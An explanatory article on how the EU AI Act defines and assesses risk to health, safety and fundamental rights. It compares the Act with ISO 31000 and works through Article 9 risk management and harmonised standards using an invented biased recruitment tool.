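# Risk to health, safety and fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

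## Two definitions of risk: the AI Act and ISO 31000

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It extends the method the EU already uses to regulate machinery, toys and medical devices to software that can harm people's rights as well as their bodies. Duties under the Act increase with risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. Companies may sell high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, only if they meet detailed requirements. Chatbots and deepfakes carry disclosure duties, and most other systems carry no duties. In *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards*, a presentation for the European Commission, Evas (2024) called this approach "enhanced product regulation".

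Anyone who assesses a high-risk system must use the Act's definition of risk, which is based on harm. Many organisations already run a risk process modelled on ISO 31000, a general standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. A process can satisfy the standard without examining the harms the Act covers, which is easy to miss because the two definitions overlap a good deal.

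### What the Act protects

As the text on the European Commission's *Article 1* page has it, the Act is meant to improve the internal market and promote trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Later articles mostly use a shorter phrase, "health, safety or fundamental rights", or a close variant of it. That phrase has legal consequences in at least four places:

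- **Article 6(3).** A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) escapes the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm to these interests.
- **Article 7.** The Commission may add a use to the list only if its risk to these interests at least equals that of the uses already there.
- **Article 9.** The provider, meaning whoever develops the system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, must run a risk management process aimed at these interests.
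- **Article 79.** National market surveillance authorities investigate systems that present a risk to these interests, and can order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall them.

The shorter phrase omits democracy, the rule of law and the environment. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue that all three still count because the Act names risks to each of them elsewhere. Article 1 supports that reading, since it presents them as part of fundamental rights. An assessor can often address them through a particular Charter right, because the Charter covers voting and environmental protection as well as privacy, non-discrimination and a fair trial.

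### The definition in Article 3(2)

Point 2 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines risk as a combination of two things: "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and how severe that harm is. The wording is the same in the text as adopted, in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024). Amendments that took effect in July 2026 changed other definitions in the article but not this one.

The Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not prescribe how to combine them. Scoring each from one to five and multiplying the scores is one method, and the next section compares the alternatives. The probability is that of harm, which is different from the probability that the system malfunctions, since a recruitment tool can work exactly as designed and still shut qualified people out of jobs.

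The Act's definition of risk counts only harm. If a recruitment tool saves a thousand employers time and wrongly rejects forty applicants, the time saved does not reduce the risk to the forty. Benefits matter elsewhere in the Act. For example, it bans emotion recognition in the workplace but makes an exception for medical and safety purposes. Gasiola and colleagues take such exceptions as evidence that the whole scheme balances harm against legitimate purposes. They also read that balancing into the word "combination" in the definition, but the word is weak support for it. The workplace exception is a specific choice by the legislator, and it does not show that a provider may subtract benefits when it estimates a risk.

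### Where the definition came from

The Act's wording comes from product safety. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its sister body for electrical standards, publish Guide 51 for people who draft safety standards. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines risk as "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". The Act uses the same words, adding only "the" and "an". The definition is older than the 2014 edition. Electropedia's *risk* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, attributes it to the guide's 1999 version. Evas told her audience that the Act's definition aligns with Guide 51 and with other EU product legislation. One such law is Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which contains a similar definition in Article 3(18).

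The definition of risk entered the Act late. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists seven versions of the Act that EU authorities published between April 2021 and July 2024. The first, the Commission's proposal, used the word "risk" throughout without defining it. The fourth, the European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, added definitions of "risk" and "significant risk". The final text kept only the definition of "risk". As a result, the Act has no general definition of significance, although Article 6(3) depends on whether a risk is significant.

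Guide 51 is still useful for reading the Act because it breaks the probability of harm into three factors: people's exposure to a hazard (a potential source of harm), the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. With a recruitment tool that marks applicants down for career breaks, exposure depends on how many applicants have had such breaks. The hazardous event is a ranking that keeps one of them from getting an interview. The harm may still be avoidable if, for example, a recruiter reads the rejected applications. The guide also has a close counterpart to the Act's "reasonably foreseeable misuse", although the Act adds misuse that results from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

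Guide 51 is less help with the word "harm", which it limits to damage to people's health, property or the environment. Discrimination and loss of privacy do not fit easily under any of those. The Act borrowed a formula designed for hazards such as burns and electric shocks and applied it to fundamental rights, but did not define harm. Evas uses the usual product-law definition, "injury or damage", which does not specify who or what is harmed and so can include harm to rights. Recital 5 also supports a broad reading. In the text that the Council of the EU published, harm may be "material or immaterial" and may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind in the way that articles do.

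The Act's articles are not quite consistent in how they use "harm". Article 6(3) applies the word to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas Article 7(1)(b), as adopted in 2024, uses "harm" for health and safety and "adverse impact" for rights. A narrow reading of Article 7 could suggest that a breach of rights is not harm, but the definition of a "serious incident" makes that reading hard to sustain in practice. For health, property and the environment, an incident must involve death or serious harm, but for rights it is enough that the system leads to an infringement of EU obligations meant to protect them. An assessor therefore has fairly good grounds for treating a rights violation as harm in itself, even if no financial or medical loss follows.

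### Risk in ISO 31000

ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the current edition of ISO 31000, defines risk as "effect of uncertainty on objectives". According to the three notes to this definition, an effect is a deviation from the expected and can be positive, negative or both. Objectives can have different aspects and categories, and can apply at different levels. Risk is usually expressed in terms of its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

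ISO 31073, the companion vocabulary, defines an objective as a "result to be achieved" (ISO, 2022). The definition leaves the content of objectives open: they may be financial or concern health and safety or the environment, and they may belong to a whole organisation or a single product. The rest of ISO 31000 is narrower. Its scope is "managing risk faced by organizations", and its stated purpose is to create and protect value. The introduction to the 2009 edition was more explicit, describing risk as the effect of uncertainty on "an organization's objectives".

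Counting gains as part of risk makes sense in the settings where this tradition developed. ISO/IEC's *Risk management* (2002), an earlier vocabulary known as Guide 73, gave the example of currency movements, which can make or lose a company money. For all safety-related matters, it stated that the definitions in Guide 51 apply and that consequences are always negative. ISO has since replaced Guide 73 with ISO 31073, which still allows specialised terms to replace its own where a discipline needs them. The disagreement between the Act and ISO 31000 is thus older than the Act, since ISO has for decades used one definition for running an organisation and another for making products safe.

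ISO put the committee draft of the third edition of ISO 31000 to ballot on 7 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 1 March. It still lists the new edition as in development, so the 2018 edition remains the one to use.

### The two definitions side by side

| | AI Act | ISO 31000 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose loss counts? | That of people whom the system may affect, and of the public interests in Article 1 | The organisation's, plus anyone else's that its objectives cover |
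| Do gains count? | No | Yes |
| What does the assessor examine? | An AI system | An organisation and its activities |
| Who chooses what matters? | The EU legislator | The organisation |

Suppose a recruitment tool ranks older applicants lower than equally qualified younger ones, and nobody outside the provider is likely to find out. The provider's objectives are revenue, a good reputation and few lawsuits. Measured against those objectives, the flaw is a small risk, and launching on time despite it may even look like an opportunity. Secrecy does not reduce the risk under the Act, because it does not lower the probability that an applicant suffers discrimination. It may raise that probability, since people who do not know why they were rejected cannot easily challenge the decision.

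The provider's own losses have some relevance under the Act, because the Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business. Gasiola and colleagues treat this freedom as a reason to keep regulation proportionate, but they do not count lost revenue among the harms that an AI system causes.

In a May 2024 presentation, Evas drew the same contrast over gains, comparing the Act's definition with one in which risk is an effect of uncertainty that can be positive or negative. Her slide referred to uncertainty about "an expected result" rather than about objectives, so it showed the difference over gains but did not address whose objectives count. Josep Soler Garrido of the Commission's Joint Research Centre came closer to that question in the second half of the presentation. He listed the definition of risk among the mismatches between the Act and ISO/IEC's recent AI standards, along with the standards'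 focus on organisations and limited attention to products.

Because of that difference, an organisation applying ISO 31000 starts from its own aims and context and asks what might disturb them, while someone assessing a high-risk system under the Act starts from the system, its intended purpose and the people it may affect. When Golpayegani and colleagues built a machine-readable vocabulary for AI risks, they found that they needed separate terms for the two kinds of effect. They kept ISO's "consequence" for effects on objectives and added "impact" for effects on individuals, groups, society and the environment.

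The Act and ISO 31000 also differ in who decides what matters. Under ISO's *Risk management* (2018), top management establishes the amount and type of risk the organisation may take. The Act fixes the protected interests in advance, so a provider cannot disregard privacy even if its customers do not care about it. Providers keep some discretion, chiefly in judging how much residual risk (the risk left after measures to reduce it) is acceptable. But Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as a level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which would rule out judging it by the supplier's own appetite for risk.

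A company could still use ISO 31000 to examine harm to outsiders closely. It can adopt "harm no one" as an objective. ISO 31073 expressly allows objectives about health and safety, and one of its notes connects objectives to the needs and expectations of all relevant interested parties. Under ISO 31000, a stakeholder can be anyone whom a decision affects, including a rejected job applicant, and the standard calls for timely and appropriate involvement of stakeholders. It also says management should recognise all of the organisation's obligations, which for a provider in the EU include the AI Act.

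ISO 31000 allows an organisation to build its whole risk process around harm to outsiders but does not require it to, so the standard cannot substitute for the AI Act's definition of risk. The standard consists of guidelines, and the organisation decides which interested parties are relevant and how to rank an objective such as "harm no one" against launching on schedule. Adding "comply with the AI Act" to the objectives helps only if someone then assesses harm as the Act defines it. Otherwise, the risk register will list the risk of fines rather than the risk of harm.

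## Assessing the risk a high-risk AI system poses to people

Article 9 of the AI Act sets out the risk management process for high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the provider identifies risks, estimates and evaluates them, takes measures against them, and revisits the assessment throughout the system's life as monitoring data come in from the market. Neither the article nor the Act's definition of risk prescribes a formula, so the assessor has to make choices that can greatly change the result.

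An invented recruitment tool illustrates those choices. It screens 100,000 applicants a year for employers in the EU. It learned from past hiring decisions and, as a result, wrongly rejects 2% of applicants because of their ethnic origin.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change Article 9 of the Act, so the 2024 text of that article is still current. The Omnibus rewrote the definition of "safety component" in Article 3 and added two definitions of company size. It also added paragraphs 1a to 1c to Article 6, which mostly narrow the group of regulated products whose AI counts as high-risk. None of these changes affects the recruitment tool, which is high-risk because Annex III lists recruitment. The Omnibus did postpone the high-risk requirements, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated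 products. A new Article 2(13) also allows the Commission to limit how Article 9 applies to those products where product law already gives at least equal protection.

### Identifying the risks

The provider must identify the "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The Act does not define "known" or "foreseeable". *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2023) proposed working definitions for the draft that still fit the final text fairly well. A risk is known if the harm has already happened or is certain to happen, and the organisation could find this out with reasonable effort, for example from a public incident database. By this standard, bias learned from past hiring is a known risk even if nobody on the provider's staff has thought of it. A risk is foreseeable if the harm has not happened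 yet but someone could already identify it. Schuett's rule of thumb is that the greater the potential impact, the more effort a provider must put into identifying the risk.

Article 9 does not list the risks to look for. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. They classified all 18 requirements in Article 9 as duties to run a process, and 27 requirements in later articles as addressing specific sources of AI risk. Their labels yielded a list of 40 such sources, including unrepresentative data, automation bias (people's tendency to over-rely on a system's output) and feedback loops that reinforce bias.

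The list is a sensible starting point, but Schnitzer and colleagues call it a minimum. For example, it leaves out changes in the data after launch, which matter for a tool whose applicants change with the labour market. Most entries are causes of failure rather than harms, so an assessor still has to connect each one to a person and a right. Unrepresentative data, for instance, can be connected to an applicant's right not to suffer discrimination. Article 9(9) adds a duty to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, which would matter if employers used the tool to fill apprenticeships.

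Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. Read literally, this would exclude a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, which would be an odd result in a safety law. The practical effect is probably smaller, because a provider cannot tell whether a risk is reducible before analysing it, and good information reduces many risks at least a little. The limit makes most sense for harm the provider cannot control, such as when an employer ignores the shortlist and hires only relatives. It does not exempt bias that comes from the provider's own training data.

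### The probability of what?

The provider must next estimate the risks from foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Suppose the instructions tell employers to have a recruiter read the applications that the tool would reject. Some busy employers will skip this, so the provider must also estimate the harm without the recruiter. The provider probably has to address the risks of misuse, too. Article 9(2)(d) refers only to measures against risks identified under intended use, but under Recital 65, which appears on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 9* page, providers should mitigate risks in light of both the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse.

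A probability must refer to some event, and the Act does not specify which one. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast of a 40% chance of rain. It could mean that rain falls at some point on 40% of similar days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today. The probability of harm from the recruitment tool can be read in at least as many ways. The second row of this table assumes that a tenth of applicants belong to the ethnic minority that the tool marks down.

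| Event | Figure |
|---|---|
| A given applicant suffers a wrongful rejection | 2% |
| A given applicant from the minority suffers one | 20% |
| A batch of 100 applicants contains at least one victim | about 87% |
| At least one person suffers one during the year | practically 100% |
| Expected number of victims in a year | about 2,000 people |

The chance that all 100 applicants avoid an error is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 13%, which leaves an 87% chance of at least one error. This calculation treats the errors as independent. If they cluster in a few occupations, fewer batches will contain an error, but the yearly total will still be about 2,000.

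All five figures describe the same tool, but a provider that reported only the first would make it look much safer than one that reported only the third. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. For harm to rights, the most useful pair is probably the rate within the affected group, which shows the risk a person in that group faces, and the yearly number of victims, which shows the scale of the harm. The 87% figure depends on an arbitrary batch size.

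### Combining probability with severity

Gasiola and colleagues set out several ways to read the word "combination" in the Act's definition of risk. The most familiar is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means adding up the results for all such events. Suppose each applicant has a 2% chance of being wrongly rejected, which has severity 1. The tool also has a security flaw that gives each applicant a 0.001% chance of being attacked by a violent former partner who obtains their leaked home address, which has severity 1,000. Wrongful rejection then scores 0.02 per applicant (1 × 2%), and the attack scores 0.01 (1,000 × 0.001%).

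So the attack, which would happen to about one applicant a year, counts for half as much as the rejections. A provider that works down its list by score would deal with the flaw second, and one with a cut-off of 0.015 would not deal with it at all. Gasiola and colleagues call this a blind spot, because extreme harms can pass as minimal risks if they are rare enough. The ranking depends entirely on the figure of 1,000, and it would reverse if the assessor had chosen anything above 2,000, so it is not evidence that 2,000 acts of discrimination are worse than one assault.

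Under a severity-first approach, the assessor sets a threshold for severity and estimates probability only for the harms that pass it. A threshold of 100 keeps the attack and excludes the wrongful rejections. A probability-first approach screens harms by probability before assessing their severity, so with a threshold of 1%, the assessor would keep the rejections and exclude the attack.

The fourth reading, balancing analysis, builds on the weighing of harm against a system's purpose described in the previous section. It also weighs how much regulation would reduce risk against what it would cost providers, deployers and regulators. That calculation is for legislators, since a provider carrying out an Article 9 assessment cannot choose how strictly the law treats the system.

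Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act combines balancing with a severity-first approach. The ban on real-time biometric identification by police in public places, for example, has exceptions but does not depend on how likely harm is. Annex III first lists uses with severe effects, and a low probability of harm can only then take a system out of the high-risk class. This is good evidence about how the Act classifies systems, but weaker evidence about Article 9, where the definition of risk gives probability and severity equal standing. Assessing severity first still works well under Article 9, as long as the severity threshold is low. A threshold that removed 2,000 cases of discrimination from the assessment of a recruitment tool would defeat the purpose of listing recruitment in Annex III.

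Many assessors avoid figures like 1,000 by ranking severity, often from one to five, and then multiply the rank by a probability. The product means very little, because a rank gives only an order. It shows that the attack is worse than a wrongful rejection, but not how much worse. Any two numbers in the right order express the same ranking, yet they can give opposite results:

| Severity labels (rejection, attack) | Rejection at 2% | Attack at 0.001% | Larger risk |
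|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.02 | 0.00002 | Rejection |
| 1 and 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Rejection |
| 1 and 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Attack |

An assessor who has only ranks for severity and probability can still set them out in a grid and decide in advance which cells call for action. This requires a judgement about each cell, which multiplying the ranks would hide.

### Risk hacking

With so many defensible methods, a provider can pick the one that gives the lowest risk estimate. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking" and warn that it could put systems in too low a class. The recruitment tool's provider could report the chance of harm per applicant and leave out the yearly total. It could also test the tool on only 30 applications, see no wrongful rejections, and estimate the risk as zero. Yet a tool with a true wrongful-rejection rate of 2% would produce that result about 55% of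 the time.

One remedy is an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with the test results. If a system makes no errors on 30 test applications, the 95% bound is nearly 10%. A provider that wants a lower estimate then has to collect more data rather than less. The Act does not require this method, and Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method of calculating risk in either the Commission's 2021 impact assessment or its later guidelines.

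Risk hacking is so far a prediction based on incentives. The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027, so no provider has yet had to defend an Article 9 assessment to an authority.

### Can anyone measure harm to a right?

A more basic objection is that rights are not quantities that anyone can trade off. Gasiola and colleagues associate it with, among others, Yeung and Bygrave's 2022 article on data protection law and a 2025 article by Malgieri and Santos on the severity of impacts on rights. Yeung and Bygrave understand fundamental rights as moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do. On that view, assigning a value to a right is arguably contradictory. Each of the 2,000 rejected applicants has a claim against discrimination, and treating the other 98,000 fairly does not satisfy that claim.

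Harm to fundamental rights is also hard to measure in practice. A loss of privacy may leave no visible trace, and people differ in how badly the same intrusion affects them. Harms are usually compared in money, which suits damage to property much better than restrictions on free expression or the denial of a fair trial. In its impact assessment, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify effects on fundamental rights, at least in money.

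Gasiola and colleagues reply that harms can be compared without putting a price on them. Judges do this when they apply the proportionality test, which asks whether a limit on a right goes further than its purpose justifies. They have to decide how serious each interference is, and over many cases their decisions produce a ranking. An assessor can similarly use a coarse scale, based on factors such as the gravity and duration of the interference. Malgieri and Santos partly support this reply. They accept that courts must measure seriousness, and argue for considering people's own perceptions alongside objective effects. Courts sometimes also put a sum on a harm. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded one person €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data to a third country.

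An ordinal scale can also include an absolute limit. Gasiola and colleagues hold that when a system affects the recognised core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose. They argue convincingly that people can compare the severity of harms to rights, but they give less reason to think that a provider should make the comparison. Unlike a court, which hears both sides and gives public reasons, a provider ranks harms to strangers before launch and has a financial interest in selling the system.

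For the recruitment tool, using a coarse scale at least makes assessors consider how serious the harm is, which the 2% figure does not measure. An applicant who loses one interview out of twenty suffers a limited harm. If most employers in a trade use the same tool, the applicant may lose all twenty, which is close to exclusion from an occupation and should rank higher.

### Reducing and testing

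Article 9(5) sets an order for reducing risk. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". It must then add mitigation and control measures, where appropriate, for risks it cannot eliminate. Finally, it must give deployers (here, the employers) the information they need and, where appropriate, training. The provider therefore cannot use a warning in the manual to replace a feasible design change. It must also consider how much knowledge and training to expect of the deployer, which will differ between a large human resources department and a small shop.

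Suppose that retraining on better data cuts the wrongful rejections from 2,000 a year to 500. If recruiters read the rejected applications, they catch 60% of the wrongful rejections, which leaves 200. The instructions explain why this review matters, but the provider expects that employers who handle half the applicants will skip it. All 250 wrongful rejections by those employers would stand, along with 100 by the employers who do the review. The realistic residual figure is therefore 350 people a year, and a provider that reported 200 would be ignoring foreseeable misuse.

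The provider has to test the system before launch, and also during development as appropriate, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined in advance. Setting the threshold first prevents the provider from adjusting it to fit the results, although the provider still chooses it. If about 300 representative applications produce no wrongful rejections, the provider can rule out, with 95% confidence, a wrongful rejection rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.001%, the level of the address leak, would take about 300,000 applications without a leak, or three years of applicants. Counting failures is impractical for harms that rare, so the provider has to examine the causes instead, for example by having security specialists try to extract addresses.

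Testing for ethnic bias can itself put privacy at risk. The provider can begin with pairs of synthetic applications that differ only in signs of ethnic origin, such as names. If it needs real data on applicants' ethnicity, it must meet the conditions of Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026. The provider may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

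### How much reduction is enough?

The Commission's original proposal required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued that this standard was unworkable, because a provider can always add another safeguard. Its main evidence came from medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers take cost into account, and a later clarification ruled out "economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should stop. Some consultants told manufacturers to keep their cost-benefit analysis in a separate document.

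Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness like the one in negligence law, which weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of precautions and their effect on the activity's usefulness. To keep the test cautious, they suggested a criterion from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a provider may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. They conceded that the stricter standard signals that the regulator will not tolerate recklessness, and that it seems to spare companies value judgements that they have a commercial interest in getting wrong. But they thought it would in practice leave those judgements to standards bodies and to whatever counts as "state of the art" in the industry.

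The final text takes something from each side:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Known and foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable | As Parliament, but only if reasonably reducible |
| Reduction by design | As far as possible | As far as technically feasible | As far as technically feasible |
| Residual risk | Judged acceptable | Reasonably judged to be acceptable | Judged to be acceptable |
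| Weighing measures against the system's benefits | Not mentioned | Included | Not mentioned |
| Outside experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Involved when relevant | Not mentioned |

The Council added the condition that risks be reasonably reducible. Together with the requirement that measures be "appropriate and targeted", this condition is the best textual argument for taking cost into account. Against that, the legislator had the option of using "reasonably" for the judgement on residual risk and left it out, and "technically feasible" does not naturally mean "affordable". But "technically feasible" applies only to design and development. For controls such as the recruiter's reading, the standard is what is "appropriate" and "adequate", which leaves more room to consider cost.

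Suppose a further round of data collection would cost €420,000 and cut the residual figure from 350 people a year to 210. That is €3,000 for each person spared in the first year. If the test is feasibility, the provider must do it. Under ALARP it probably must as well, since €3,000 hardly seems grossly disproportionate to preventing an act of discrimination. The two tests would give different results if the same improvement cost €40 million. It is safer for a provider to treat feasible design changes as mandatory, and to reject one because of its cost only in extreme cases and with written reasons. Under Recital 65, providers should in any case justify and document their significant decisions.

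Article 9(5) requires that, once risk has been reduced as far as required, the remaining risk also be acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall. The Act gives no numerical limit, and the job of proposing criteria has been left to a draft European standard. The provider judges acceptability first, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree. Discrimination remains unlawful under EU equality law even if the risk is judged acceptable. If the provider has made every feasible change and still cannot justify 350 wrongful rejections a year, it may not put the tool on the market.

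## Adapting an ISO 31000 process to the AI Act

The company that sells the recruitment tool probably keeps a risk register, a list of things that could go wrong for the business, each with a likelihood and a cost. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 2,000 people a year, and the company's lawyers expect 1 in 500 of them to sue and win €10,000 each. That makes four payments, or €40,000 a year. Retraining the tool on better data would cut the wrongful rejections to 500 a year and the expected payments to €10,000, but it would cost €200,000. The company would save €30,000 a year and need nearly seven years to recover the cost, so if it wants its money back within a year, it will leave the tool as it is.

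ISO 31000 allows this reasoning because it deals with the effect of uncertainty on the company's objectives. The other 1,996 victims cost the company nothing, so they do not affect the result.

The risk of a fine can change the company's decision. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider that breaches its obligations for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). If the company estimates a 5% chance each year of a €5 million fine, and retraining would remove that risk, retraining saves an expected €280,000 a year and the company approves it. If the chance of a fine is only 1%, the saving falls to €80,000 and the company again does nothing. Without retraining, the applicants suffer the same discrimination in both cases. A company that counts only its own losses therefore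 protects applicants only to the extent that the law penalises the harm and an authority is likely to enforce the penalty.

ISO 31000 also treats sharing a risk, for example through insurance or contracts, as a legitimate response. The company could insure itself against claims or make employers promise to cover them. Either would lower the risk recorded in its register, but rejected applicants would still not get interviews. The measures in Article 9(5), which start with design changes, all aim to reduce the harm itself.

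### Why the international AI standards fall short

EU product laws usually set only essential requirements and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission asks a European standards body to write a standard, checks the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't must show by other means that its system complies. The Commission traced this arrangement back to 1985 in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman.

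In May 2023, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC (the European committees for general and electrotechnical standardisation), to draft standards for the AI Act. It replaced this request with an updated one in 2025. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists ten subjects for the standards, including risk management and quality management. The request does not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

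ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and controls with which an organisation governs its AI, and companies can obtain a certificate for it. *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela et al., 2023) found that the international standards then under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements.

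The JRC's 2024 brief was more critical. It criticises ISO/IEC 42001 by name and ISO/IEC's work on risk in general. According to the JRC, existing international work tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act must address risks to individuals. A document that contains only guidance also cannot give a presumption of conformity, because it has no requirements to comply with. Both points apply to ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 and consists of recommendations.

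The brief gives the personal views of Soler Garrido, Evas and five others, but the European Commission later officially reached the same conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001. It assessed the standard against Article 17 of the Act, on quality management, found "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the overall objective, and ruled the standard unsuitable. A company therefore gains no presumption of conformity from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, though the certificate may still be useful evidence that someone is responsible for the company's AI.

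### What to keep and what to replace

A company can keep most of the administration in its ISO 31000 process, because under either approach it needs people with defined responsibilities for risk, scheduled reviews and good records. The JRC found some technical and organisational clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 that a European quality management standard could reuse. Article 9(10) of the Act also lets a provider combine its Article 9 process with risk procedures it must already run under another EU law, so the Act does not require a second department.

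The content of the register has to change, however. For the recruitment tool, the old and new entries might look like this:

| | Company's own risk | Risk under Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A rejected applicant wins a discrimination claim | The tool rejects an applicant because of ethnic origin |
| Who bears the loss | The company | The applicant |
| Size | Four claims and €40,000 a year | 2,000 people a year, and 20% of applicants from the minority |
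| Responses | Retrain, insure, settle or accept | Retrain, then add a recruiter's review, then inform employers |
| When to stop | When the next measure costs more than it saves | When the company has reduced the risk as far as required and what remains is acceptable |

The event in the left-hand column happens months after the harm, and only if people find out why the tool rejected them. If the assessor records the rejection instead, the company's chances in court no longer affect the estimate.

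The organisation also needs to replace its risk criteria, the scales it uses to judge how large a risk is. Many companies define a severe consequence as a loss above some sum, such as €1 million. On that scale, discrimination against 2,000 people is minor if it costs the company less than that. A scale for applicants could instead run from one lost interview to exclusion from an occupation. The company's staff may not know how a rejection affects someone who has been out of work for a year, so it makes sense to ask applicants or organisations that represent them. The company can do this through the stakeholder consultation in its existing ISO 31000 process, with almost no changes.

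Decisions to accept a risk change the most, because the company can no longer weigh its profit from a launch against the harm. The retraining that looked wasteful costs about €133 for each person it spares in the first year, and both tests in the previous section, technical feasibility and ALARP, would require it. Although the Act does not require this, it would be prudent for the person who signs off the remaining risk not to have a bonus that depends on the launch date.

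The company can keep its old entry, since it still has to budget for lawsuits and fines. But it should not use that entry to decide how much protection applicants get.

Some people working on AI risk have kept the ISO 31000 process but changed what it measures. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, used the process in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). That guidance concerns data protection law rather than Article 9, but the vocabulary by Golpayegani and colleagues covers the AI Act and also builds on ISO's terms. These are good reasons to think the steps of ISO 31000 can support an assessment of harm to rights, provided that whoever does the assessment includes people's interests.

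### From the first proposal to prEN 18228

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI standards, at first planned to build on the international standards. *AI Risk Management*, a proposal that the British Standards Institution put out for comment before the EU adopted the Act, describes the plan. The committee would compare standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894 with Article 9 and write new text where they fell short. The proposal covered risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but "with impact for individuals, organisations, market and society". Under that wording, the company's €40,000 could have counted as an impact of the same risk as the discrimination.

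The draft that emerged in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, is narrower. It follows "established principles of product-safety-focused risk management" and is primarily for providers. Anyone with an ISO 31000 process should first read this sentence from its scope: "This document is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations." The draft covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure when it can affect people's health, safety or rights. Two of its basic terms, "risk management" and "risk management file", come from documents about medical devices. An informative annex of about a page, near the end, deals with ISO 31000.

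A provider using the draft traces harm through four links: a hazard, a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and the harm itself. The public part of the draft doesn't define these terms, but their usual meanings in product safety suggest how they would apply to the recruitment tool. The hazard is the bias that the tool learned from past hiring decisions. In the risk scenario, an employer in a hurry lets the tool reject applications that no recruiter reads. The hazardous situation arises when an applicant from the minority applies to that employer, and the harm is the wrongful rejection. Separating the links is useful because a provider can act on more than one of them, for example by retraining the tool to reduce the hazard or by having a recruiter review applications to interrupt the scenario.

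Entries in an ISO 31000 risk register often start with the lawsuit that follows a harm to a person. To convert each entry, a company can ask what happened to a person before the company lost money. This will miss some harms because many victims never complain, so the company also has to work forwards from the hazards to the harms they could cause.

The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but does not specify acceptable levels. Its table of contents includes a management policy for setting the criteria and separate processes for individual and overall residual risk. The criteria must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, which supports the broad reading of Article 9 in the previous section. The recruitment tool's provider would therefore have to set a limit on wrongful rejections that includes those by employers who skip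 the review.

It must also consider the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which the draft takes to mean currently accepted good practice rather than the latest research. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had worried that standards bodies and industry practice would make the value judgements in the Act. The draft leaves much of that work to the provider, with industry practice as a reference point.

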